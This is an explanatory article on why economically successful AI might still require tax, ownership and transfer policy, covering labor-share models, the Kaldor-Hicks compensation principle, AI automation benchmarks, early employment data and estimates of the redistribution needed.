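# Why successful AI would still need economic and social policy

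## Why might successful AI still need deliberate policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought, such as writing, programming, design and analysis. Much of the public debate about AI concerns systems that go wrong or that people misuse. Economists also worry about what happens if AI succeeds, meaning that the systems work, firms and households use them widely, and the economy produces more as a result. Even then, many people could become poorer, governments could run short of revenue, and political systems could come under strain. The outcome would depend on policies on taxes, ownership, and help for people whose work has lost its value.

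The most extreme form of success would be *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it a little more strictly, as machines that do every such task better than people and without their help. The argument for policy does not depend on AI getting that far, but it gets stronger the closer AI comes, so it matters how close AI is now.

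### How much paid work can AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that can operate software by themselves over many steps, on real commissions. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online platform Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements, data analyses and product designs. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and earned $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They judge whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and they agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

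In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026 it reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that score for the company's new model, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous Fable model.

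Some of the rise comes from better equipment. The first agents had a limit of $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the testers were giving each model up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticize the model's drafts, and they allowed Anthropic's Fable 5 $150 a project. A real buyer would also use the best setup, so the better equipment is a weak reason to discount the rise. The $150 limit is a better reason for caution, because it is not far below the median human price of $200 and the automation rate measures only quality, not money saved.

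The projects also cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labor, work that involves dealing directly with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge, so 41% of these projects is far from 41% of jobs. A job is also more than a series of separate commissions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tried AI on the regular tasks of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the standard that the group applies to its staff, but every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision if a colleague had handed it in. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard.

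Wide use and higher output lag further behind. Growiec and colleagues describe the economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganize around a new tool. Success is therefore uncertain, but the argument requires only that it be a realistic possibility, and a score that rises sixteenfold in thirteen months makes it one.

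### How output becomes income

Everything an economy produces in a year becomes somebody's income, mainly as wages for workers or as profits, interest, dividends and rent for owners of assets. The *labor share* is the part of national income that pays for work, and the *capital share* is the part that goes to owners of assets. Governments redistribute some of this income through *transfers*, which are payments such as pensions and unemployment benefits that are not in exchange for goods or work. The taxes that fund transfers each need a *tax base*, which is what the government taxes, such as wages for a payroll tax, spending for a sales tax or profits for a corporate tax.

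AI can raise total output and still lower workers' pay if labor's share of income falls far enough. In an invented economy of ten people, nine workers earn $50,000 each and one owner receives $150,000, so output is $600,000 and the labor share is 75%. AI then raises output by 50%, to $900,000. If the labor share stays at 75%, each worker's pay rises to $75,000. If it falls to 50%, pay stays at $50,000. If it falls to 40%, each worker's pay drops to $40,000 and the owner receives $540,000. A 20% payroll tax would then raise $72,000, down from $90,000, even though output is higher.

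Which of these happens depends largely on whether AI is a *complement* to workers, making their work more valuable, or a *substitute*, doing the work in their place. Economists' models differ on when wages would fall. *Total factor productivity* (TFP), the usual measure of technological progress, doesn't show who receives the gains. It is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so it rises when the same hours and machines yield more. In the ten-person economy, it rises by the same amount whoever gets the extra $300,000.

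Ownership is more widely spread in the real world than in the example, but much less widely than work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, give the United States a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They say wealth is more unequal than income because everyone has exactly one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

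Income inequality across a population can be written as a weighted sum. The inequality of each source of income (human work, physical capital, AI) is weighted by the square of that source's share of national income, and further terms account for the tendency of the same people to own both capital and AI. If enough income shifts from work to capital and AI, total inequality rises even if nobody's holdings change relative to anyone else's. This result assumes that, without policy, the distribution of ownership stays the same. If share ownership broadens by itself, there is much less reason to worry about this.

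### The argument in five steps

1. AI raises output, perhaps by a great deal.
2. Output reaches people mainly through work and ownership. Most people own little, so they depend on work.
3. Public revenue and political influence lean on work too. Governments tax wages heavily, and people whose labor the economy needs have a bargaining power that people living on transfers may lack.
4. If AI lowers the value of work, neither markets nor existing law automatically makes good the loss.
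5. Whether most people gain from successful AI therefore depends on policy.

Someone can accept all five steps without believing that wages will fall. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, makes this kind of conditional argument in the Complexity Science Hub's *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*. He treats wider inequality from AI as a serious risk but "not inevitable", wants society to fully compensate the losers, and thinks that in the long run people may need income from outside the labor market.

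The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and there is a decent case against it. Markets offset much of the harm from lost work. Cheaper goods let a given wage buy more, earlier waves of machinery created new kinds of work, and many workers own some capital through a pension or a house. Existing law also helps, since taxes on profits raise more revenue when profits rise and unemployment insurance pays out without new legislation. These might be enough if the loss of work is mild or slow.

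Nothing ensures that support for displaced workers grows with their losses. An employer who can rent a machine for $20,000 a year has no reason to pay a person $50,000 for identical work, and that person's pay can fall even when the market is working as it should. Unemployment insurance in most American states stops after about 26 weeks because legislators designed it for people between jobs. Payroll taxes, which finance much of the support displaced workers would need, bring in less when more people need it.

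In some plausible versions of success, keeping today's laws unchanged would leave most people worse off than they could be, and perhaps worse off than they were before AI. This claim is stronger, and more worth debating, than the trivial one that every distribution of income depends in some sense on policy because law defines property, patents and contracts.

### The compensation principle

Economists have a standard test for approving a change that hurts some people, and AI can pass it even if most people lose. The test grew out of a debate over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Repeal helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. The economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call this a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption Lionel Robbins had already attacked as unwarranted.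 Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939, as the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, that economists didn't need to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. They could call the change a gain if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

John Hicks took up the idea within months. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared the older method, which added up people's satisfactions, to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. Averaging the readings requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. With Kaldor's test, an economist can skip the averaging and check only whether the change produces enough to compensate every loser in full.

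Kaldor thought the economist had only to show that compensation was possible. Whether the landlords should get any was "a political question", as quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Hicks did not insist on payment either, though he urged reformers to be more explicit about which tax changes would deliver it. A change that passes the Kaldor-Hicks test is therefore only a potential *Pareto improvement*, the term, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, for a change that in fact leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Pareto himself was stricter than Kaldor and Hicks, arguing in an 1894 article cited by Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) that compensation should count only if it is carried out.

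In the ten-person economy, when the labor share falls to 40%, the owner gains $390,000 and the nine workers lose $90,000 between them. The owner could give each worker $10,000 and still keep $450,000, three times the old income. AI therefore passes the test, even if the owner gives the workers nothing. So the claim that the gains from AI are large enough for everybody to benefit can be true while nine people out of ten lose.

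A rise in national income is not enough to show even that the winners from a change could compensate the losers. Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that both a change and its reversal can pass the compensation test when the change increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another. Paul Samuelson went further in 1950, showing that a higher national income, valued at the new prices, does not prove that society could make everyone better off. AI that increased the supply of nearly everything would avoid this problem, but AI that made software abundant while some other good became scarcer might not.

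### History of the idea

John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its best-known name, "technological unemployment", in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He used the term for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to be temporary. He predicted that within a century, living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Living standards rose as he predicted, but the workweek did not fall to fifteen hours. He wrote little in the essay about who would own the machines.

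In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade imagined automation reducing labor's share of income in a society where a few people own most of the property. The owners would become immensely rich, and many of the rest would end up as their servants. Meade thought that forcing wages up would reduce employment and that the taxes needed for a larger welfare state would weaken incentives. He leaned toward spreading property ownership more widely, with some assets in public hands. Current proposals for universal basic capital (a share in productive assets for everyone) and state investment funds grew out of this idea.

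Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz applied the compensation principle to AI in a 2019 book chapter on income distribution and unemployment. They asked when technology that replaces workers produces an actual Pareto improvement. If governments can redistribute at no cost, they can always turn a potential improvement into an actual one. In practice, redistribution is costly, and without it workers can end up worse off, which gives them good reason to resist the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz did find some grounds for optimism, because as machines multiply, the owners of things in fixed supply, such as land, earn higher returns, and a government can tax those returns without discouraging production.

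Growiec and colleagues expect that under transformative AI, the share of income going to physical capital, especially robots and *compute* (the chips and data centers that run AI), will rise toward 100 percent. Wages would then no longer be the main way an economy distributes income among people.

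## How could wages fall while the economy grows?

In a competitive market, an employer pays for an hour of work roughly what that hour adds to output. That amount can shrink while total output rises, so wages can fall in a growing economy. Whether AI would lower wages for most workers, some or none depends on which parts of their work it takes over and what is left for them to do.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

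The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as many tasks, each of which a firm gives to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A loan officer, for example, checks documents, calculates risk, calms nervous applicants and decides hard cases, and software may be good at only some of these tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it *displacement* when a machine takes over a task from a person. Displacement by itself lowers wages, because the same number of workers compete for fewer tasks.

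Two effects counter displacement. Automation makes products cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. People also invent new tasks that they do better than existing machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call *reinstatement*. Wages fall if displacement outweighs both effects. The worst technology for workers is therefore one that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. A machine that costs $19 an hour and replaces a worker who costs $20 takes over the whole task but saves so little that it creates hardly any new demand.

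Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the firm's choice as a comparison of output per dollar. The firm uses a machine for a task if

ψk / r ≥ ψl / w

where ψk is how much of the task one unit of capital does, r is the cost of renting that unit, ψl is how much one hour of labor does, and w is the wage. Suppose a machine processes 50 forms an hour and costs $25 an hour, so the firm gets two forms per dollar. A worker who processes 30 forms an hour can keep the task only at a wage of $15 or less. If the machine's cost falls to $10, the most the worker can earn from this task is $6. The worker is as productive as before, and the firm is better off. Most workers escape this by moving to a task at which machines are worse.

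A whole group of workers can hit such a ceiling long before AI does everything. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of workers. Substitutable workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do work that AI can do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and also work in other industries. The third group, which includes doctors, teachers and managers, uses AI but doesn't build it or compete with it.

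Once AI is productive enough to compete, the substitutable workers' pay follows the falling price of AI, so it drops in absolute terms while total output rises. The doctors' and teachers' wages grow in line with GDP, and the engineers' wages grow faster. The pay gap between engineers and substitutable workers depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers would not narrow it. Everybody in the model keeps a job, so the whole loss comes as lower pay. Real workers might lose their jobs instead, which a later section covers.

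Wages also depend on which part of a job is automated. If software takes over the routine part, the worker spends more time on the part that needs skill, and pay can rise. If it takes over the skilled part, many more people can do what remains, and pay can fall. Wages have historically fallen when automation hit workers' most expert tasks hardest, according to Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) in *Discussion*, who cite work by Autor and Thompson.

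Reinstatement is the hardest part of this framework to forecast, because nobody can list tasks that don't exist yet. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, new kinds of expertise that people didn't foresee become valuable, and society's problem is moving workers from old work to new. In the other, machines make human expertise economically worthless. The main difference is whether reinstatement continues.

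### A model of the whole economy

Growiec and colleagues study what happens to labor as a whole. They write the economy's output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is total output. K is physical capital, meaning buildings, equipment, and the chips and robots that AI needs. H is human cognitive work, and AI is the cognitive work that software does. The function G combines H and AI into one supply of instructions, S. The function F combines those instructions with physical capital to produce output. Machines and instructions are useless without each other, so K and S are always complements, but the relation between people and AI inside G changes as AI improves.

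Growiec and colleagues illustrate G with a standard formula:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight of human work, between 0 and 1, and ω (omega) measures how easily AI can replace people. If ω is negative, no amount of AI makes up for a lack of people. If ω is between 0 and 1, AI can do the work without people, and at exactly 1 the two are interchangeable. F has the same form, with an exponent θ (theta) that is always negative.

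When the exponent is negative, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income because its price falls faster than its quantity rises; when the exponent is positive, its share grows. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI will grow faster than human cognitive work, and their results depend on how far AI can replace people.

If AI remains a tool (ω below zero), it becomes plentiful and cheap while people stay scarce. AI's share of income rises at first, then shrinks toward zero. Labor's share recovers until labor and physical capital divide all income, much as before AI.

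Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, but a fraction κ (kappa) of the essential tasks still requires people. Workers move into those tasks, where they are scarce and therefore well paid. This is an example of *Baumol's cost disease*, named after William Baumol, who observed that work whose productivity barely improves, such as playing in a string quartet, gets more expensive relative to everything else. Output rises much more than when AI is only a tool, and the squeeze on labor may last longer, but the long-run income shares are the same. The recovery depends on workers being able to move, so a displaced bookkeeper benefits only by getting into one of the tasks that still need people.

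Under full automation (ω above zero), people are no longer essential, and the shares of income going to labor and to the owners of AI software both tend to zero. Software can spread almost instantly to whatever hardware is available, so cognitive work becomes abundant, while the physical capital that complements it, such as chips and robots, becomes scarce. Physical capital's share of income therefore tends to 100%. AI software's share may rise sharply for a time, and manual workers may also do well for a while if there are too few robots for AI to operate.

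Growiec and colleagues don't put numbers in their model, but a simple version illustrates how AI growth can affect pay. This example assumes equal weights in both functions, θ = −1, and one unit each of physical capital, human work and AI. AI then grows 100-fold, with ω = −1 if it is a complement and ω = 1 if it is a substitute. Output and wages both start at 100.

| What happens | Output | Wage | Labor share |
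|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| AI complements people, physical capital fixed | 133 | 177 | 33% |
| AI replaces people, physical capital fixed | 196 | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| AI replaces people, physical capital keeps pace with S | 5,050 | 100 | 0.5% |

When AI replaces people and physical capital does not grow, output nearly doubles but wages almost vanish. People compete with abundant AI for the same few machines, so one more person's instructions add almost nothing to output. If physical capital keeps pace, wages return to their starting level, but the economy is fifty times larger and labor receives only 0.5% of its income. The numbers are invented and the 100-fold figure is arbitrary, but the example shows that whether wages fall could depend on how fast firms can build chips and robots.

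*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less gloomy result about pay. In its model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work if it has enough compute. A worker then earns what the compute needed to replace that worker could produce elsewhere. If doing an accountant's hour of work takes ten units of compute, and each unit could produce $4 of output in another use, the accountant earns $40 an hour. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI. Unlike the workers in the table, people in this model don't need scarce machines to do their work.

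Wages nevertheless stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income goes to zero, because computing power grows far faster than the population. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Even billions of brains would add a negligible amount to that.

Restrepo's finding of higher wages comes from comparing full automation with no automation at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so the result doesn't guarantee that they would gain from full automation.

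### Weak links

The best reason to expect wages not to fall is that production has *weak links*, tasks that limit everything else if they go badly. Jones often uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Better engines would not have helped. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) makes the comparison with computing. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

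Jones and Tonetti put this into a model in which every task is essential. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it at 0.3, far below 1. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

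Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2% at most for any σ up to 0.5. Cognitive work that people could do from a computer might be a third of GDP. Making that free would raise output by just under 20%, but this result is sensitive to σ. The gain is 50% when σ is 0.5, and output more than triples when σ is 0.75.

Workers who do the scarce tasks that remain can earn more when other tasks are automated. Jones's slides on the subject use radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do much more than read scans. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wage, but automating all of them lowers it, as Jones expects for Uber drivers. Weak links therefore protect labor as a whole better than they protect any particular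 worker.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the American private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. Automation moved income toward capital, but machines also got cheaper, which moved some of it back. The task figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti got them by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". But the pattern holds even if the figures are far off, since most families once farmed, most now don't, and labor still receives most of the income. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes the same point in noting that households spend far more on housing and health care than on computers, because computing is so cheap.

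### What if no weak link is left?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept nearly all of this history and still expect labor's share of income to fall to zero. They are responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that capital has long been a good substitute for labor, so inequality grows as the rich save. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each new unit earned less and workers became more valuable, which kept inequality from this source in check.

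There is good evidence that capital has not easily replaced labor so far. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that the two have not been highly substitutable, at least in the United States. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already produce without labor, it could have multiplied by itself, and each new invention would have permanently raised the growth rate.

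With full automation, robots don't need people to operate them, so each additional robot remains useful and the share of income going to robot owners rises toward 100%. The past stability of labor's share of income is therefore poor evidence against Trammell and Patel, who also expect that share to be stable as long as people remain the bottleneck.

Jones and Tonetti simulate futures that differ only in how good machines eventually become at the hardest tasks. If machines can do every task at some finite cost, then as wages rise, firms automate even the last one, and capital's share of income goes to 100%. If people must always do 3% of tasks, labor's share eventually recovers to 100%. In an intermediate case, the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks forever without reaching zero, and capital's share stays near 36%.

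Predictions about wages depend on whether there will always be at least one essential task that machines can't do at any finite cost. A task that is merely expensive to automate doesn't qualify, because automating it becomes worthwhile once wages are high enough. The task must also be essential, because if people stop spending more on human work as they get richer, that work can survive without keeping labor's share up. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that output always requires physical work that only people can do, and that this work always has the same weight β in production. Labor's share then settles at β however much compute there is. If β is 10%, workers get 10% of output forever, and their pay grows with the economy.

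For work that could play this role, Jones and Tonetti suggest helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. Some of these qualify only because they seem hard for robots, which could turn out to be wrong. Sports are different, because spectators want to watch people compete. Thompson and colleagues raise this preference for people as an objection to Restrepo, who had already argued that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. An AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never tires might win over most patients, and few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine.

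Restrepo is more convincing about medicine than about sports. But a taste for human performers could support most of the workforce only if it absorbed a large and lasting share of spending, and nobody knows whether it would. Trammell and Patel find it "hard to deny" that the last weak links will be automated, because automating all work would be so valuable. That is a reason to expect people to try, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. The AI tests in the previous section cannot settle this, because they left out physical work and work with clients, where the most plausible weak links are.

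Growth figures may not soon show whether some tasks will always need people. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at the pace typical of private business, the growth paths with and without such tasks are indistinguishable for about 75 years. When they assume the pace of the computer industry, income explodes before 2060 unless some tasks remain human. In practice, then, the pace of automation matters nearly as much as whether it eventually covers every task.

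### Who owns the capital?

If labor's share of income fell to zero, people's incomes would depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel reason that if everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the coefficient for wealth, as capital's share approached 100%. The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

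Rich and poor people also own different kinds of assets, which makes things worse. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stock in 2022. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in real estate, mostly homes. A modest house in Kansas City isn't used to build chips or robots, so its owner gets little from an AI boom. The gains would go to the owners of firms, and perhaps especially to the owners of private startups that ordinary investors can't buy into. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

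Trammell and Patel also expect the gap to keep widening after the transition. Rich people save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns, partly because they have access to investments that others don't. Today, rising wages counteract this, and people without capital can work their way up. In a fully automated economy, the income Gini would stabilize at a very high level, perhaps 0.95, if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same returns, and unequal saving would push it higher. They concede that AI might make it easier for small savers to pool their money, but doubt that this would close the gap.

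This part of the argument assumes full automation. In the Growiec model, if AI is a tool or automates only some tasks, AI's share of income eventually shrinks and inequality falls back toward its level before AI. A Gini coefficient measures only how income is divided, not how well poor people live. The next section considers whether growth could be fast enough to make up for a small share of income.

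### What the data show so far

None of the available data show a general fall in employment from AI. The most detailed American evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations where a language model could do the most work.

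Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the least exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% below in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The details fit the task view. The decline is concentrated in occupations where, according to usage data from Anthropic's Claude, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. One possible reason is that AI is better at knowledge that people can write down, which is what new graduates bring, than at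 knowledge that comes from experience.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this, and there are several reasons to be careful:

- Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks when they control for the education that an occupation requires. Education might be the true explanation, or it might be part of how AI affects jobs.
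- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample has too many large firms and too many AI-exposed occupations to be typical of the country.
- Young people who can't get an exposed job may take a less exposed one. That would raise employment in the comparison group, and the 19% would then overstate the number of jobs lost.

The most common rival explanation is higher interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and made firms cautious about hiring. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. They also find the same pattern when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. Tucker (2026), which they cite, finds a similar raw pattern by age and industry in government records. AI probably explains some of the gap, but there is not yet a good estimate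 of how much.

Other studies find little effect, though many of them measure averages across age groups, which can hide a drop in hiring among young workers, who are a small part of the workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. These agree with the ADP figures for the workforce as a whole. In 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero.

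The evidence on pay is weaker still. In the ADP data, firms have changed how many people they employ, but base pay has changed little, so the falling wages in the models have not yet appeared in these data. This would make sense if employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut somebody's salary.

Labor's share of income has fallen, but much of the decline came too early for AI to be the main cause. *Why US productivity gains no longer reach workers*, from the investment firm PIMCO, reports that the American labor share reached a record low in the third quarter of 2025, in data that go back nearly eighty years. Jones and Tonetti's figures show that much of the shift toward capital happened between 2000 and 2023, before generative AI could have had much effect on the whole economy. For Europe, Growiec and colleagues cite Minniti and others (2025), who found that AI development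 lowered the labor share across European regions. A lower labor share does not necessarily mean lower pay, however.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls findings from current data "necessarily weak signals about the future". The ADP records stop in June 2026, and about two-thirds of the rise in AI's score on freelance projects came after July.

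## Would fast growth pay for the losses by itself?

A smaller share of income doesn't hurt workers if total income grows fast enough to make up for it. In the ten-person economy, AI raised output by 50%, so workers broke even when their share fell from 75% to 50%. If AI makes a real economy grow much faster, the losses described so far might be small or cheap to compensate.

### The break-even labor share

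The economist Alex Tabarrok does this arithmetic for a whole economy in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Tyler Cowen. He asks what transfer would keep workers' total income on the path it would have followed without AI. As a share of GDP, the answer is

s0 × ((1 + g0) / (1 + g1))^t − s1

Here s0 and g0 are the labor share and annual growth without AI, s1 and g1 are the same figures with AI, and t is the number of years. The first term is what workers would have earned without AI, as a share of the larger economy with AI. The second is the share they actually earn. If the result is negative, workers earn more than they would have without AI, even without any help.

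Tabarrok assumes that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5%, GDP after ten years is about 34% larger than it would have been, and the labor share can fall to about 45% before workers lose anything in total. At 10% growth, GDP more than doubles relative to the no-AI path, and the labor share can fall to 28%. He then compares three views of the next ten years:

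| View | Growth with AI | Labor share | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, following Acemoglu: AI replaces few tasks profitably | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimist, including Tabarrok: AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Techno-optimist, following Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the third view, AI displaces three-quarters of labor income, but a transfer of about 5% of GDP is enough to restore workers' total income. Federal payroll taxes already raise about 6%.

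Restoring workers' income is a modest target. Suppose GDP in year ten would have been 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. In the techno-optimist case, GDP is 213, of which workers earn 49 and owners receive 164. Transferring 11 from owners to workers would bring workers back to 60 and leave owners with 153, nearly four times what they would have had without AI. By Kaldor's standard the workers would be fully compensated, but as a group they would have gained nothing from an economy more than twice the size.

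### What if the losses come first?

Tabarrok's figures all describe year ten, but the losses could arrive well before the growth does. Suppose growth is 5%, but firms automate so quickly that the labor share falls to 50% by year three. The formula then gives a transfer of 5% of GDP. If the share stayed at 50%, workers would no longer need a transfer a little after year six. These figures and the ones below are not Tabarrok's, but come from putting earlier years into the formula. The figures below give the lowest labor share at which workers still break even.

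| Growth with AI | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58% | 57% | 54% |
| 5% | 55% | 52% | 45% |
| 10% | 48% | 41% | 28% |

A ten-point fall in the labor share over three years would be about nine times as fast as the American decline between 2000 and 2022, which Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, puts at about 8 points. But in Tabarrok's techno-optimist case the share falls even faster, by 37 points in ten years.

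The answer also depends heavily on growth. If the labor share falls to 22.9%, the transfer is 5.3% of GDP when the economy grows by 10% a year, but 22% when it grows by 5%. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes "very difficult" if AI cuts labor's share sharply without much growth. Weak links could produce that combination. Under Jones and Tonetti's main assumption, making all cognitive work on a computer free would raise output by just under 20%. That would make up for a fall in the labor share from 60% to about 50%, but not for a larger one.

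One adjustment favors Tabarrok. He assumes the labor share would stay at 60% without AI, but the American labor share was already falling and might have kept falling anyway. If it would have reached 57% by year ten without AI, the techno-optimist transfer drops to 3.9% of GDP.

A model of taxes also suggests that the middle of the transition is the hardest part. Jackson and Kanik look for a way to tax the engineers who build AI, and give the revenue to the workers AI replaces, that would leave no group of workers worse off. The table below applies their formulas to a simple case with equal numbers of engineers and substitutable workers, where only engineers build the AI. Wages and output start at 100, and AI productivity is 1 when AI first competes with people.

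| AI productivity | Output | Substitutable workers' wage | Engineers' wage | Tax on engineers that keeps the others at 100 | Tax on engineers that shares gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 106 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 505 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

A tax on engineers that only makes up substitutable workers' losses peaks at a quarter of the engineers' pay, when output has risen by only 25%. It then falls, because a small share of very high pay eventually covers the loss. Growth does therefore make compensation cheap in the end, as Tabarrok expects, but a government that wants everyone to gain equally has to keep raising the rate.

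Taxing AI companies instead might not raise enough at first. If one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits initially grow more slowly than the workers' losses. In the same simple case, the profits catch up only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when it first competed with people, and until then the government has to tax the engineers too. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so real governments would find all of this harder.

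### The losers inside the total

Stable total labor income doesn't protect any particular worker, as Tabarrok grants. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the extreme one, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%, so total labor income hardly changes. Yet cognitive occupations lose income while other occupations gain. Restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations to its no-AI level would take about 9% of GDP, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change.

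Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is, for three reasons. One is that occupations can shrink without anybody retraining. An accountant retires, and a young person who might have replaced her becomes a nurse. He admits this won't do much by 2030, and it does nothing for a 45-year-old accountant. Firms already seem to be adjusting by hiring fewer young people, according to the ADP payroll data, so much of the loss falls on people starting out.

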